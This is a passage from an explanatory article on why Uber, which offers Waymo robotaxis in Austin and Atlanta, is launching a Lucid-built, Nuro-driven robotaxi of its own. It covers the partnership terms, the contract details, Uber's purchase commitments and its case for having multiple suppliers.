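# Why Uber, which carries Waymo's robotaxis, is launching one of its own

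## How Waymo's cars came to be offered in the Uber app

Uber is an American company best known for its app for ordering car rides from nearby drivers. Waymo develops self-driving cars. It began as a secret project inside Google and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2023, Uber began offering rides in some of Waymo's cars. In January 2026, at the CES trade show, Uber unveiled a self-driving car of its own. The carmaker Lucid builds it, and the software company Nuro supplies the system that drives it. Uber plans to offer rides in these cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo already sells rides without Uber.

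A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Companies tend to use the wider term autonomous vehicles, or AVs, which also covers self-driving delivery vehicles. The software, sensors and computer that drive the car make up its driving system, which Waymo calls the Waymo Driver. Waymo rates its system at Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, according to federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A Level 4 system needs no human to take over, but it works only within a defined area and set of conditions, so robotaxi companies open city by city and publish a map for each. During testing, companies often put a safety operator, a trained person ready to take control, in the driver's seat.

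Waymo has charged for robotaxi rides in Phoenix since 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Quartz, citing TechCrunch, reported that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars that summer and provided more than 500,000 trips a week. Uber wants to be an aggregator, an app that sells rides from many drivers it doesn't employ and fleets it doesn't build. It settled on that role after spending about five years developing its own driving system.

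### Uber's attempt to build a driving system

Uber gave the work to its Advanced Technologies Group, or ATG, which had many of its staff in Pittsburgh. In December 2016 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permits California required. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered them off the road about a week later, as Maxwell recalls in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (2026). Uber continued testing in Tempe, Arizona.

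By then Uber had also bought Otto, the start-up of former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski. Waymo sued, alleging that Levandowski had taken its trade secrets and that Uber had used them. The trial opened in San Francisco on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled just before its fifth day began. *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, worth about $244.8 million at Uber's $72 billion valuation. Uber also promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, although the suit had concerned only hardware.

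Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, expressed regret but denied that any secrets had reached Uber. In the same statement, *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement*, Khosrowshahi (2018) called Alphabet a partner, an important investor and a competitor, five years before Uber began offering Waymo's robotaxis. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to criminal charges arising from the case, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

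Five weeks after the settlement, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of ATG's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the system recognised that a collision was imminent, its braking could not handle the situation. Uber had designed the system not to perform emergency braking at that point and to rely on the safety operator to intervene. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing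 factors, and attributed both to an "inadequate safety culture".

Money explains the timing of Uber's sale of ATG, its self-driving unit, better than the lawsuit or the crash does. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that ATG was burning roughly $500 million a year and would run out of funds by the end of 2021, the year in which Uber hoped to turn a profit. Investors, including SoftBank, had been pressing Khosrowshahi for months to reconsider. News reports often give the lawsuit and the crash as the reasons. Liedtka (2025), in *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta*, for instance, writes that the company reversed course after the legal battle and sold the unit after the crash. The dates fit that account only loosely, because Uber kept ATG for more than two and a half years after the crash, and in 2019 it sold about 14%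 of the unit to SoftBank, Toyota and Denso for $1 billion.

Uber sold ATG, its self-driving unit, in December 2020 to Aurora, a self-driving start-up with about 600 employees to ATG's 1,200. Uber received no cash. It invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake, and Khosrowshahi took a seat on Aurora's board (Aurora, 2020). Aurora agreed to launch its self-driving vehicles on Uber's network, though it planned to start with trucks. Uber therefore stopped paying to develop its own driving system but could still offer rides in Aurora's vehicles if they became available. Its later deals with robotaxi companies are broadly similar, and the deal with Waymo has put the most cars on the road.

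### Phoenix, then Austin and Atlanta

Waymo and Uber, former opponents, announced their partnership in May 2023. Waymo (2023) described a multi-year agreement under which a set number of its cars in Phoenix would carry Uber's passengers and Uber Eats orders. Rides began that October. Customers who requested one of Uber's ordinary ride types within Waymo's territory of some 225 square miles might be offered a Waymo instead. Those who wanted to be sure of getting a Waymo could still book one in the company's own app, Waymo One (Waymo, 2023). Deliveries followed in April 2024, starting with restaurants in Chandler, Tempe and Mesa. According to Waymo's *Phoenix residents can now experience Uber Eats delivery* (2024), customers would take their phones out to the car and collect their food from the trunk.

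The Phoenix partnership stayed small. Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026) quotes an Uber spokesperson calling it "an intentionally limited deployment" of "just over a dozen vehicles". The companies completed hundreds of thousands of trips before the rides ended in May 2026. The partnership let them practise working together, but it gave Uber little control over the market because riders in Phoenix could always go to Waymo directly.

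The terms were different in Austin and Atlanta, where the public would be able to book Waymo's cars only through Uber under an agreement that Waymo announced in September 2024 (Waymo, 2024). Uber would also manage and dispatch the fleet, which was to grow to hundreds of cars. Waymo had already been driving its own employees around Austin, and it planned to offer rides to a limited number of other people through Waymo One before moving the service to Uber.

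Both companies had reasons to offer Waymo's cars in the Uber app. Waymo's head of business development, Nicole Gavel, told Axios for *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat* (2025) that partners would help bring the service to more people in more places. Axios added that Waymo's core expertise was in self-driving technology, not in running ride-hailing networks or fleets. The latter claim is somewhat doubtful, because Waymo's own app was by then selling more than 200,000 trips a week. Uber argued that the arrangement would keep expensive cars busy. Lung's *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros* (2024) quotes Khosrowshahi on "a hybrid network that's partially autonomous, partially manned", meaning one app that can send either a robotaxi or a human driver. At busy times, human drivers can take the requests that the robotaxis can't cover.

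Uber began offering Waymo's cars in Austin on 4 March 2025, across 37 square miles from Hyde Park through downtown to Montopolis (Uber, 2025). Atlanta followed on 24 June with 65 square miles. By that day Austin had 100 Waymos, and riders there rated their trips 4.9 stars on average, according to Maredia (2025), the Uber executive in charge of its autonomous business. By September 2026, Austin had more than 300 cars and Atlanta more than 200, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Herger (2026). The service areas had grown to over 150 square miles in Austin and over 100 in Atlanta.

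Popa reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026) that Waymo will launch its own app in both cities in January 2028. In *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies* (2026), Huang expects the contract with Uber to expire that May.

### A ride in Austin or Atlanta

Riders in these cities cannot specifically request a Waymo. Uber says they can raise their chances of getting one by turning on "Autonomous vehicles" under the ride preferences in their account settings. To get one, a rider has to request UberX (Uber's standard ride), the somewhat more expensive Uber Comfort, or the electric version of either. People who choose a larger car, a shared ride or the premium service always get a human driver. Uber's guide for riders, *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*, also rules out airport trips and teenagers' accounts.

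Whether a rider gets a Waymo depends mostly on where the cars are, because requests close to a free vehicle get priority. Waymo warns that it cannot guarantee a match. If there is a match, the rider's phone shows a notice with an "Accept ride" button. A rider who declines or does not answer gets a human driver. Uber assured its drivers in *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026) that the fare is the same in both cases, so someone who requests an UberX pays the UberX price even if a Waymo comes. The Waymo can still cost less for people who normally tip, since the app does not prompt for a tip after a driverless trip.

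The car is an electric Jaguar I-PACE. It pulls up with the rider's initials on a roof dome and waits seven minutes. The rider taps "Unlock car" in the Uber app, which also has buttons for the trunk and the horn. Up to four people can ride, as long as nobody sits in the driver's seat. The rider starts the trip from the app and can choose the music and temperature on a Waymo screen in the car. Riders can call support at any hour through the Uber app or that screen. Waymo's support staff may also call into the car, for example when a passenger is slow to get settled, and the cabin microphones are on only during such calls. After the trip, the Uber app prompts the rider for a rating. If the rider has left a bag behind, Uber's support team takes the call.

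Uber is responsible for charging, cleaning and repairing the cars and for running the depots. Waymo handles the driving system, remote oversight of the cars, roadside assistance and part of the rider support. A fleet-management company called Avomo cleans, charges and maintains the cars for Uber, and it was still running Waymo's operations in both cities in July 2026, according to Axios' *Hertz's next act* (2026).

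Uber takes the order, charges the fare and decides which requests go to human drivers. But passengers who enjoy the ride are in a car with Waymo's name on it, driven by Waymo's system. Each company can reasonably think of those passengers as its own customers.

### Partners in some cities, rivals in others

The partnership never extended to Waymo's largest markets. When the Austin service opened, Engadget's *Waymo and Uber's Austin robotaxi expansion begins today* contrasted it with San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo sold rides only through Waymo One. Uber's human drivers were competing with Waymo for passengers in both cities. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) cites state figures showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, more than the whole Phoenix pilot with Uber produced in over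 two and a half years. Herger repeats a breakdown that puts more than 1,200 Waymos in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The 500 or so cars in Austin and Atlanta are roughly one in eight of Waymo's national fleet of about 4,000.

The two companies also did not add any shared cities. Waymo went on to open in Miami, Nashville and several more cities in Texas, where, as Insurance Journal noted, it works with other fleet managers and competes with Uber for passengers. In Nashville it agreed to offer some of its cars through Lyft, Uber's main American rival. By the summer of 2026 Uber and Waymo were also preparing to compete in London. Uber had no Waymos to offer in the Bay Area, where in November 2026 it and its partners began to test the Lucid car with nobody in the driver's seat.

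## The robotaxi shown at CES and how much of it is Uber's

Lucid, Nuro and Uber unveiled their robotaxi in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026. It is a modified Gravity, the three-row electric SUV that Lucid sells to the public. Lucid is a Californian maker of luxury electric cars, majority-owned by an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Nuro, also from California, started out making small delivery robots and now supplies its driving system to other companies.

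The joint announcement, published by Lucid (2026), described the car as production-intent, meaning close to the factory version but still open to change. RTTNews' headline, *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Reveal Production-Ready Robotaxi* (2026), overstated its readiness. Nuro had begun road tests only the month before, using engineering prototypes with safety operators, according to Reuters' *Lucid, Nuro, Uber debut robotaxi ahead of launch this year* (2026). In August, Lucid (2026) reported that it had begun delivering "production-validation" cars, which carmakers use to check a design and its manufacture before full production. The companies had planned to open the service in the Bay Area by the end of 2026, but the date is now the first quarter of 2027, according to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*.

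### The car and its equipment

The robotaxi has three kinds of sensor, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras can read traffic lights, signs and lane markings. Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, which gives the car a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings even in the dark. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and copes better with rain and fog. The lidar units are solid-state (Rogerson, 2026, *Uber, Lucid and Nuro unveil robotaxi at CES*), so they have none of the spinning parts of older designs.

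The sensors are in the bodywork and in a low roof unit called the Halo, and together they cover 360 degrees around the car. The Halo also has an LED display that shows the passenger's initials, much like the roof dome on a Waymo, and gives updates from pick-up to drop-off.

The sensors send data to Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor computer, which runs Nuro's software. Software of this kind identifies what is around the car, predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. The car's controls then steer and brake. Lucid says the Gravity suits this work partly because its electrical and control systems have backups. With no driver to take over, the car needs them so that a single failed circuit doesn't disable the brakes or steering.

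The car seats up to six passengers, depending on the layout, compared with four in Waymo's Jaguar. Uber could therefore send it to people who order a larger vehicle, who always get a human driver in Austin and Atlanta. Passengers can use the screens to adjust the heated seats, temperature and music, contact support or ask the car to pull over. Nuro says the screens also show what the car has detected and what it is about to do, such as change lanes or yield to a pedestrian.

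Uber designed what the announcement calls the "in-cabin rider experience", most visibly what passengers see and do on the screens. The seats, body and motors are based on the Gravity, which Lucid already makes, so the phrase can make Uber's part in the car sound larger than it is.

### Which company does what

Lucid's contract with Uber gives more detail on who does what. Lucid published it, with many passages blacked out, as an attachment to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors. Lucid engineers the robotaxi, which the contract calls the "Gravity Plus", and builds it with the self-driving hardware installed, following specifications from Nuro. It builds the car at its factory in Casa Grande, Arizona, though the contract also lets it use its plant in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, or another site. Nuro supplies the software that makes the car a Level 4 vehicle.

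The legal responsibilities are divided the same way. Lucid must ensure that the car meets vehicle safety standards and that a human may drive it on public roads. Between Lucid and Uber, only Lucid can decide on a recall. Nuro alone must show that the car meets the rules for self-driving. It also prepares the safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Nuro can send software updates directly to the cars, and Lucid neither tests them nor accepts liability for defects in them. Uber, Nuro or both are responsible for self-driving permits.

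Uber gave Lucid a list of changes it wanted to the standard Gravity, but the published contract does not disclose them. Lucid generally needs Uber's written consent to alter the robotaxi, but the exceptions are broad. Lucid may make changes the law requires, fix hazards and performance problems, and alter anything that does not affect Nuro's specifications. A committee with two members from each company meets at least once a month to oversee the work. Each company has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so Uber cannot overrule Lucid there.

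Khosrowshahi described the programme as "purpose-built just for the Uber platform". That fits the service better than the vehicle, which is an adapted family SUV. Waymo's Jaguar is also an adapted consumer car, so the Lucid's origin is little guide to how well it will work as a robotaxi. But it makes Uber's supply depend on the success of a model designed for other customers.

Uber may not own every car in the fleet. According to Nuro, Uber has licensed the Nuro Driver and will own and operate the cars "along with its third-party fleet partners". IndustryWeek's *Uber, Lucid and Nuro Team Up on Robotaxis* (2025) reported that either Uber or its partners would own them. The contract lets Uber name outside fleet companies that may buy cars from Lucid to carry Uber's passengers, and those purchases count towards the number Uber has promised. A passenger could therefore book through Uber and ride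 in a car made by Lucid, driven by Nuro's system and owned by another company.

### What Uber has agreed to buy

Uber and Lucid signed the contract on 16 July 2025 and announced it the next day. Uber agreed to buy $300 million of new Lucid shares and hold them for at least 18 months. Lucid was to spend the money on developing and building the robotaxi and on general business needs. Uber also committed itself and its fleet partners to buying at least 20,000 Gravity robotaxis within six years of the start of production. Lucid was aiming to start production in late 2026.

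Uber invested in Nuro at the same time. *Uber, Lucid, Nuro partner to launch 20,000 U.S. robotaxis* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Uber promised "multi hundred million-dollar investments" in Lucid and Nuro, but Uber did not disclose Nuro's share. Capital Brief's *Uber signs multibillion-dollar deal for 20,000 robotaxis and 5% stake in Lucid* adds that Uber was to take a seat on Nuro's board, and cites a Financial Times estimate that the order was worth roughly $2 billion, including Nuro's sensors. That comes to about $100,000 a car, though Lucid blacked out the actual price.

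On 14 April 2026, Uber agreed to invest another $200 million in Lucid, bringing its total to $500 million, and the companies raised the minimum order to 35,000 cars. Lucid (2026) announced the larger order as an expansion of the existing robotaxi partnership, which could give the impression that Uber had ordered 15,000 more of the cars shown at CES.

The guaranteed order for that car appears to have halved, from 20,000 to 10,000. Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that Uber signed a second contract for at least 25,000 robotaxis based on a different vehicle, the Lucid Midsize. The first contract allowed later purchases to replace up to 10,000 of the Gravitys, and the filing says the companies applied this provision to reach a combined total of 35,000.

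The Midsize is cheaper than the Gravity, with a planned starting price below $50,000 for the ordinary version. Khosrowshahi said it offered "an even clearer path to stronger unit economics", meaning a better return on each car or trip. Most of the 35,000 cars are Midsizes, which were not yet in production when Uber ordered them. Lucid does not expect to start building the robotaxi version until late 2028, so the service will have to start with the Gravity.

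Uber's promise to buy also depends on Lucid continuing to make the ordinary versions of both models, meeting quality standards and delivering on time. Purchases of the Midsize outside the United States depend on permits. Lucid may stop making the Gravity at any time, as long as it gives Uber notice and, if Uber asks, negotiates in good faith over extending production. If they cannot agree on an extension, the rest of Uber's minimum order under the first contract lapses.

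This condition matters because Lucid is a small manufacturer. It built 2,954 cars of all models in the third quarter of 2026, after cutting one of two shifts at its Arizona factory (Dnistran, 2026, *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*). At that rate, 10,000 robotaxis would take up about ten months of its output. Lucid's capacity is higher than this figure suggests, because it was deliberately building less while it sold off existing stock, but Uber's order is still large for the company.

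The largest number in Uber's plans, 100,000 vehicles, is a target that Uber and Nvidia announced on 28 October 2025. Nvidia said it could support Uber in reaching that number "over time, starting in 2027", in a statement reproduced in Pipeline's *NVIDIA Makes the World Robotaxi-Ready With Uber Partnership to Support Global Expansion*. The companies gave no year for completing the expansion. Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) described the number as a goal that Uber hoped to reach eventually, but some headlines, including Transport Topics' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis*, made it sound like an order.

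Nvidia also described the network as "level 4-ready". According to GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream*, a level 4-ready car has the equipment to drive itself but may still need further testing or a regulator's approval. The 100,000 vehicles would include delivery vehicles as well as robotaxis, and Uber's other partners would help develop them. The Lucid car has an Nvidia Drive computer and could count towards this total, so adding the 35,000 Lucids to the 100,000 might count the same cars twice.

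Uber's commitments vary widely in strength. The $500 million is an investment in shares, which Uber does not get back if the robotaxi fails. The 35,000 cars are a contractual minimum with conditions attached, and the 100,000 vehicles are an ambition. According to Kothari, a little over 100 Gravitys had been testing on public roads in San Francisco and Houston as of November 2026.

### How much Uber controls, compared with the Waymo partnership

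Uber's contract with Lucid gives it several powers that it lacks over Waymo's cars, but the difference is not equally large on every point.

| | Lucid robotaxi | Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the car | Lucid's badge; Lucid needs Uber's consent to add other markings | Waymo's |
| Price of a ride | Charged through Uber's app | Charged through Uber's app, at the usual Uber fare |
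| Choice of city | Uber's, where Nuro's system can operate and regulators allow it | Requires Waymo's agreement |
| Number of cars | Depends on Uber's orders and Lucid's output | Depends on how many Waymo supplies |
| Data | Terms between Uber and Lucid are confidential | Few terms are public |
| Driving system | Nuro's, under licence | Waymo's |
| Other ways to book | None announced | Waymo's own app from January 2028 |

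Uber gains most from being able to choose the city and the number of cars. With the Lucid car, it can offer robotaxis in the Bay Area without asking a competitor for vehicles, and it can order more if the service does well. It also takes on a risk it doesn't have with Waymo's cars, since Uber or a fleet partner will have paid for the Lucids whether or not passengers use them.

Uber gains less control over price. It already charges its usual fares for Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta, so it does not need its own robotaxi to set prices there. Owning the cars could make it easier to cut fares, because Uber would not have to agree terms with Waymo, but it would still have to cover the cost of the cars and whatever it pays Nuro.

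The Lucid car, like a Waymo, will carry another company's badge, but Lucid sells cars and has no ride-hailing app that could draw away Uber's passengers. The contract also bars Lucid from marketing to Uber's users in connection with the deal unless the companies agree otherwise. A passenger who likes the Lucid could conceivably buy one, but would have to use the Uber app to ride in the robotaxi again, whereas a Waymo passenger will be able to book the next ride directly from Waymo once its app opens in Austin and Atlanta.

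It is less clear how long Uber will remain the only company with such a car. Nuro advertises the robotaxi as "available exclusively on Uber". The contract's exclusivity section restricts Lucid for a limited period, but the published version leaves out the length of that period and what Lucid may not do. Nuro calls its technology a "universal autonomy platform", a description aimed at more customers than Uber. Exclusivity for this car would not necessarily stop a rival from offering a different car with Nuro's driving system.

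It is also unclear whether Uber will get more data from the Lucid car. Recordings from a robotaxi's sensors are valuable because engineers can use them to improve a driving system. Lucid blacked out the contract's entire appendix on data sharing, and Uber's licence from Nuro is a separate agreement. Uber has some driving data of its own, which it agreed to share with Nvidia, but that does not establish who may keep and use the recordings from the new robotaxi.

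Uber controls neither Waymo's driving system nor Nuro's. If Nuro's software proves unsafe or too cautious, Uber cannot fix it. Its investment and board seat give it some influence over Nuro that it does not have over Waymo. But replacing Nuro would probably require a new agreement with Lucid, because the contract names Nuro as the software supplier and the car's hardware follows Nuro's specifications. Uber could more easily buy a different robotaxi from other partners.

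The car is Uber's "own" in a commercial sense. Uber ordered it, will offer it only through its app, and will own the fleet together with companies it chooses. Uber did not develop the vehicle or its driving system. Under this arrangement, Uber no longer has to rely on Waymo for robotaxis in the Bay Area, but it needs Lucid to keep building the car and Nuro to make it drive well.

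## Uber's case for a robotaxi supply of its own

Uber has plenty of passengers but no self-driving system of its own. Its customers make about 300 million trips a week, counting rides and deliveries. Waymo, its largest American supplier of robotaxis, is also a rival. Uber's executives argue that the company should spend money to help other suppliers reach the market so that it can choose among them, and the Lucid car is part of that plan.

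### Why Uber wants more than one supplier

Khosrowshahi made the argument most directly on 5 August 2026, after an analyst asked about press reports on Uber's relationship with Waymo. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he called Waymo "a very, very important partner" but said Uber wanted to make sure it was "not dependent on one partner". He said Uber had time to develop its other partnerships and create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials", meaning good business terms.

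If Uber had no other supplier, Waymo could ask for a larger share of each fare, send its cars to other cities or stop supplying Uber altogether, though Khosrowshahi did not say what it might do. Szumski (2026) notes in *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, that Waymo increasingly enters new American cities alone. Uber intends to keep offering Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta while their agreement lasts, even after Waymo's own app opens there, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

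A second supplier could help Uber even if that supplier's cars cost more to run than Waymo's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a passenger pays $20 for a ride and Waymo spends $10 providing it, which leaves $10 for the two companies to divide. If Uber's only alternative is to send a human driver and keep $4, Waymo needs to offer it only slightly more than $4. If Uber can instead send a Lucid at a total cost of $13, it can keep $7 without Waymo, so the threat of doing so raises the least it would accept from Waymo by $3 a ride.

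That advantage disappears if Waymo can fill the same car through its own app and keep the whole $10. Uber therefore gains the most bargaining power in cities where Waymo still needs Uber's passengers. Waymo may stop needing them in Austin and Atlanta in 2028. After that, Uber would need other robotaxis mainly to replace Waymo's.

Uber is spending money on robotaxi supply now, as part of the more than $10 billion it expects to commit to AVs, instead of waiting for other robotaxi companies to mature and then signing them up. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on Uber's August call that buying shares in companies that develop driving systems gives Uber a clearer view of their plans and puts it at the "front of the line" when their systems are ready. Uber also supports carmakers that need commitments from a buyer. The Lucid deal follows the same reasoning, because a carmaker has little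 reason to prepare a factory for robotaxis without orders, and a software company can't prove its system at scale without cars. S&P Global (2026) describes the approach as remaining a platform while investing selectively in vehicles and infrastructure "to secure supply".

Uber is also collecting driving data for its partners. Its AV Labs unit is assembling hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors to record the situations that ride-hailing cars encounter. Khosrowshahi says developers, who used to write many of a driving system's rules themselves, are now moving to models that learn to drive from enormous amounts of data. Each developer would otherwise have to gather that data alone, but Uber can collect one set and share it with all of them. If this works, newer companies could catch up with Waymo sooner, and Uber would have more suppliers to choose from.

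Uber's case depends on several robotaxi companies succeeding. Khosrowshahi expects them to, and compares robotaxis with AI models. Several leading models emerged, along with open-source alternatives, although many people had thought one would dominate. He also pointed out that AVs, unlike AI models, are physical, regulated machines that companies have to introduce one market at a time. He thinks this makes Uber more useful, because it already has customers in those markets. But it could equally favour whichever robotaxi company gets established first. A rival with a better driving system would still need cars, depots and permits in each city, whereas a better AI model can reach customers everywhere within days.

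Khosrowshahi's view gained some support on 16 November 2026, when Uber began offering rides from Zoox in Las Vegas. Zoox, which Amazon owns, developed its own driving system and a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, and it will keep its own app. Singh (2026) writes in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* that Khosrowshahi wants developers to compete over the car while Uber controls the passenger, booking and payment. Zoox's decision suggests that a company with its own app may still want Uber's customers. But Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026) presents the deal as help for a company trying to catch up with Waymo and Tesla. Waymo needs such help less, so Zoox's decision is weak evidence of what Waymo will do.

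### How robotaxis and human drivers could share the work

Uber also argues that robotaxis earn more when they work alongside human drivers. In Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Khosrowshahi named this hybrid network as one of the company's six priorities and said it would give Uber "unmatched flexibility and efficiencies". The reason is that demand for rides varies during the day. A robotaxi's owner pays for it even when it is parked, whereas Uber doesn't pay for a human driver's car when the driver stays at home.

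If a city needs 100 cars at quiet times and 300 at peak times, a company that uses only robotaxis must have 300 to serve everyone. If the service runs for 20 hours a day, four of them at peak demand, 200 of those robotaxis will stand idle for 16 hours. Uber could use 100 robotaxis all day and add 200 human drivers at peak times.

| | Robotaxis only | Robotaxis and human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis needed | 300 | 100 |
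| Human drivers at peak times | 0 | 200 |
| Robotaxi hours available each day | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Robotaxi hours in use each day | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| Utilisation (share of available time in use) | 47% | 100% |

Suppose each robotaxi costs $100 a day to own. That is $5 an hour for a car that works 20 hours a day, but $25 an hour for each of the 200 extra cars, which work only the four peak hours. The extra cars are worth buying only if each saves at least $25 for every hour it replaces a human driver. They might well become worth buying if robotaxis became much cheaper or drivers more expensive, so the hybrid network makes the most sense while robotaxis cost a lot to own.

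The example makes some generous assumptions. Robotaxis need time for charging and cleaning, so none would be in use 100% of the time. A company could also do some of this work while its cars were idle anyway. The example treats robotaxis and human drivers as interchangeable, although Uber's robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta do not take airport trips or large groups. It also assumes that 200 people will drive for four hours a day and accept that robotaxis get all the work at other times. Finally, a company with only robotaxis does not have to buy enough for the peak, because it could own 200, charge more at busy times and let some customers wait or go elsewhere.

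There is some evidence that Uber keeps robotaxis busy. On Uber's August call, Khosrowshahi said that AVs on its network often make between the mid-20s and the low 30s in trips per day. Waymo's fleet-wide figures for the summer of 2026 work out at roughly 18 trips per car per day. The comparison is rough because Waymo's fleet total may include cars being tested or repaired, and some of its cities are new. Trips per day also don't account for a trip's length or price.

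The hybrid network mainly gives robotaxi companies a reason to put their cars on Uber, as Waymo has in Austin and Atlanta, and it does not require Uber to buy any. With the Lucid, Uber and its fleet partners would take on the risk of owning the cars but keep more of the benefit when those cars are busy.

### The Lucid among Uber's other robotaxis

Uber has more than 30 AV partners, but they include makers of delivery robots and drones, and Technopolis News notes that some are not yet in commercial service. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) puts the number of robotaxi makers at more than a dozen.

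In November 2025, Uber listed AV launches in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh, Austin and Atlanta, and expected to be live in at least ten cities by the end of 2026, according to TheFly. WeRide, a Chinese company, is its partner in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. By August 2026, Uber was live in seven cities and had raised its target to 15. Khosrowshahi did not name the seven cities on the call. He counts a city as live even if its cars have a human operator on board, so a live city may not have driverless cars.

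Uber's AV rides have since started in at least two more cities, bringing the total to at least nine if none of the original seven has closed. On 19 August, Uber (2026) announced its first AV rides in Europe, in Zagreb, where the Chinese company Pony.ai provides the driving system and Verne operates the service. In September, Uber and the British company Wayve began rides in London with a human still in the car, according to the German news report *Neuer Meilenstein* (2026).

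Las Vegas could be a tenth, unless Uber had already counted it in August. Uber now has two suppliers there. Zoox arrived in November, and Broderick (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, that Hyundai-owned Motional was serving Uber's customers without human operators. Whether the total is nine or ten, it is not close to 15, and the Lucid's launch in the Bay Area, which Khosrowshahi had listed for 2026, has been delayed until 2027.

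Uber also expects to work with the Chinese company Baidu in London and with Wayve in Tokyo, and it plans to bring Zoox to its app in Los Angeles in 2027. It has committed $50 million to expanding its AV service in Dubai, where driverless rides are due to reach Jumeirah, Downtown Dubai and the financial district by 2027, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026). Yildirim reports in *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (2026) that Uber plans to operate in 28 cities by the end of 2028. On the call, however, Khosrowshahi gave that figure for the Nvidia partnership alone, so the total could be higher.

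Uber has many partners but still relies heavily on Waymo. ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) quotes Khosrowshahi's forecast of about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027. The 500 or so Waymos in Austin and Atlanta would make up over 70% of the 700. If Waymo still supplied only about 500 cars in 2027, other companies would have to supply about three-quarters of the 2,000. The Lucid is one of the few robotaxis Uber has already ordered in large numbers, so a further delay to it would make the 2027 target harder to reach.

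### Why the Lucid starts in the Bay Area

The Bay Area is a difficult place to introduce a new robotaxi. When Uber announced the location in October 2025, Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) pointed out that the service would compete directly with Waymo's. Uber has said that it generally wants several suppliers, but the likely reasons for starting in the Bay Area are inferences from the circumstances.

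Uber's most important reason for launching its own robotaxi is probably that it has no Waymos to offer in the Bay Area. In Austin, a Lucid would add to the robotaxis Uber already offers, but in San Francisco, anyone who wants a robotaxi has to leave the Uber app to book one. The longer Uber goes without robotaxis there, the more time its customers have to get used to booking them elsewhere.

Many people in the area have also ridden in a Waymo or at least seen one, so Uber should have less trouble persuading them to get into a car with no driver. But they will know what a good robotaxi ride is like, and may notice if the Lucid takes longer to arrive, drives more hesitantly or serves fewer streets.

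The location is also convenient for Nuro's engineers, who can inspect a car or return to a difficult junction without travelling far. Nuro is based in Mountain View, which AiSeek lists as one of the first four cities for driverless testing, along with Palo Alto, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. But these cities are in Silicon Valley, some 30 miles or more south of San Francisco, and driving well there would not prove that the Lucid can handle that city's hills and crowded streets.

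Uber's later plans suggest that it wants more than one kind of robotaxi in San Francisco. On Uber's August call, Khosrowshahi said he expected cars using Nvidia's driving system there in 2027 and perhaps Rivian's in 2028. Rivian, an American electric carmaker, is developing both the vehicle and the software. If all three arrive, Uber could compare their costs and performance in the same city, and it would be hurt less if one supplier failed.

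Uber does not appear to be in immediate trouble without robotaxis of its own. Khosrowshahi said its trip growth had accelerated in the second quarter of 2026 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where people can book Waymos without Uber. But Krishnamurthy said Uber was also reinvesting savings on insurance in California, and credited this with faster growth there. The figures therefore do not show how well Uber would do against Waymo without that spending.

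### The effect on human drivers

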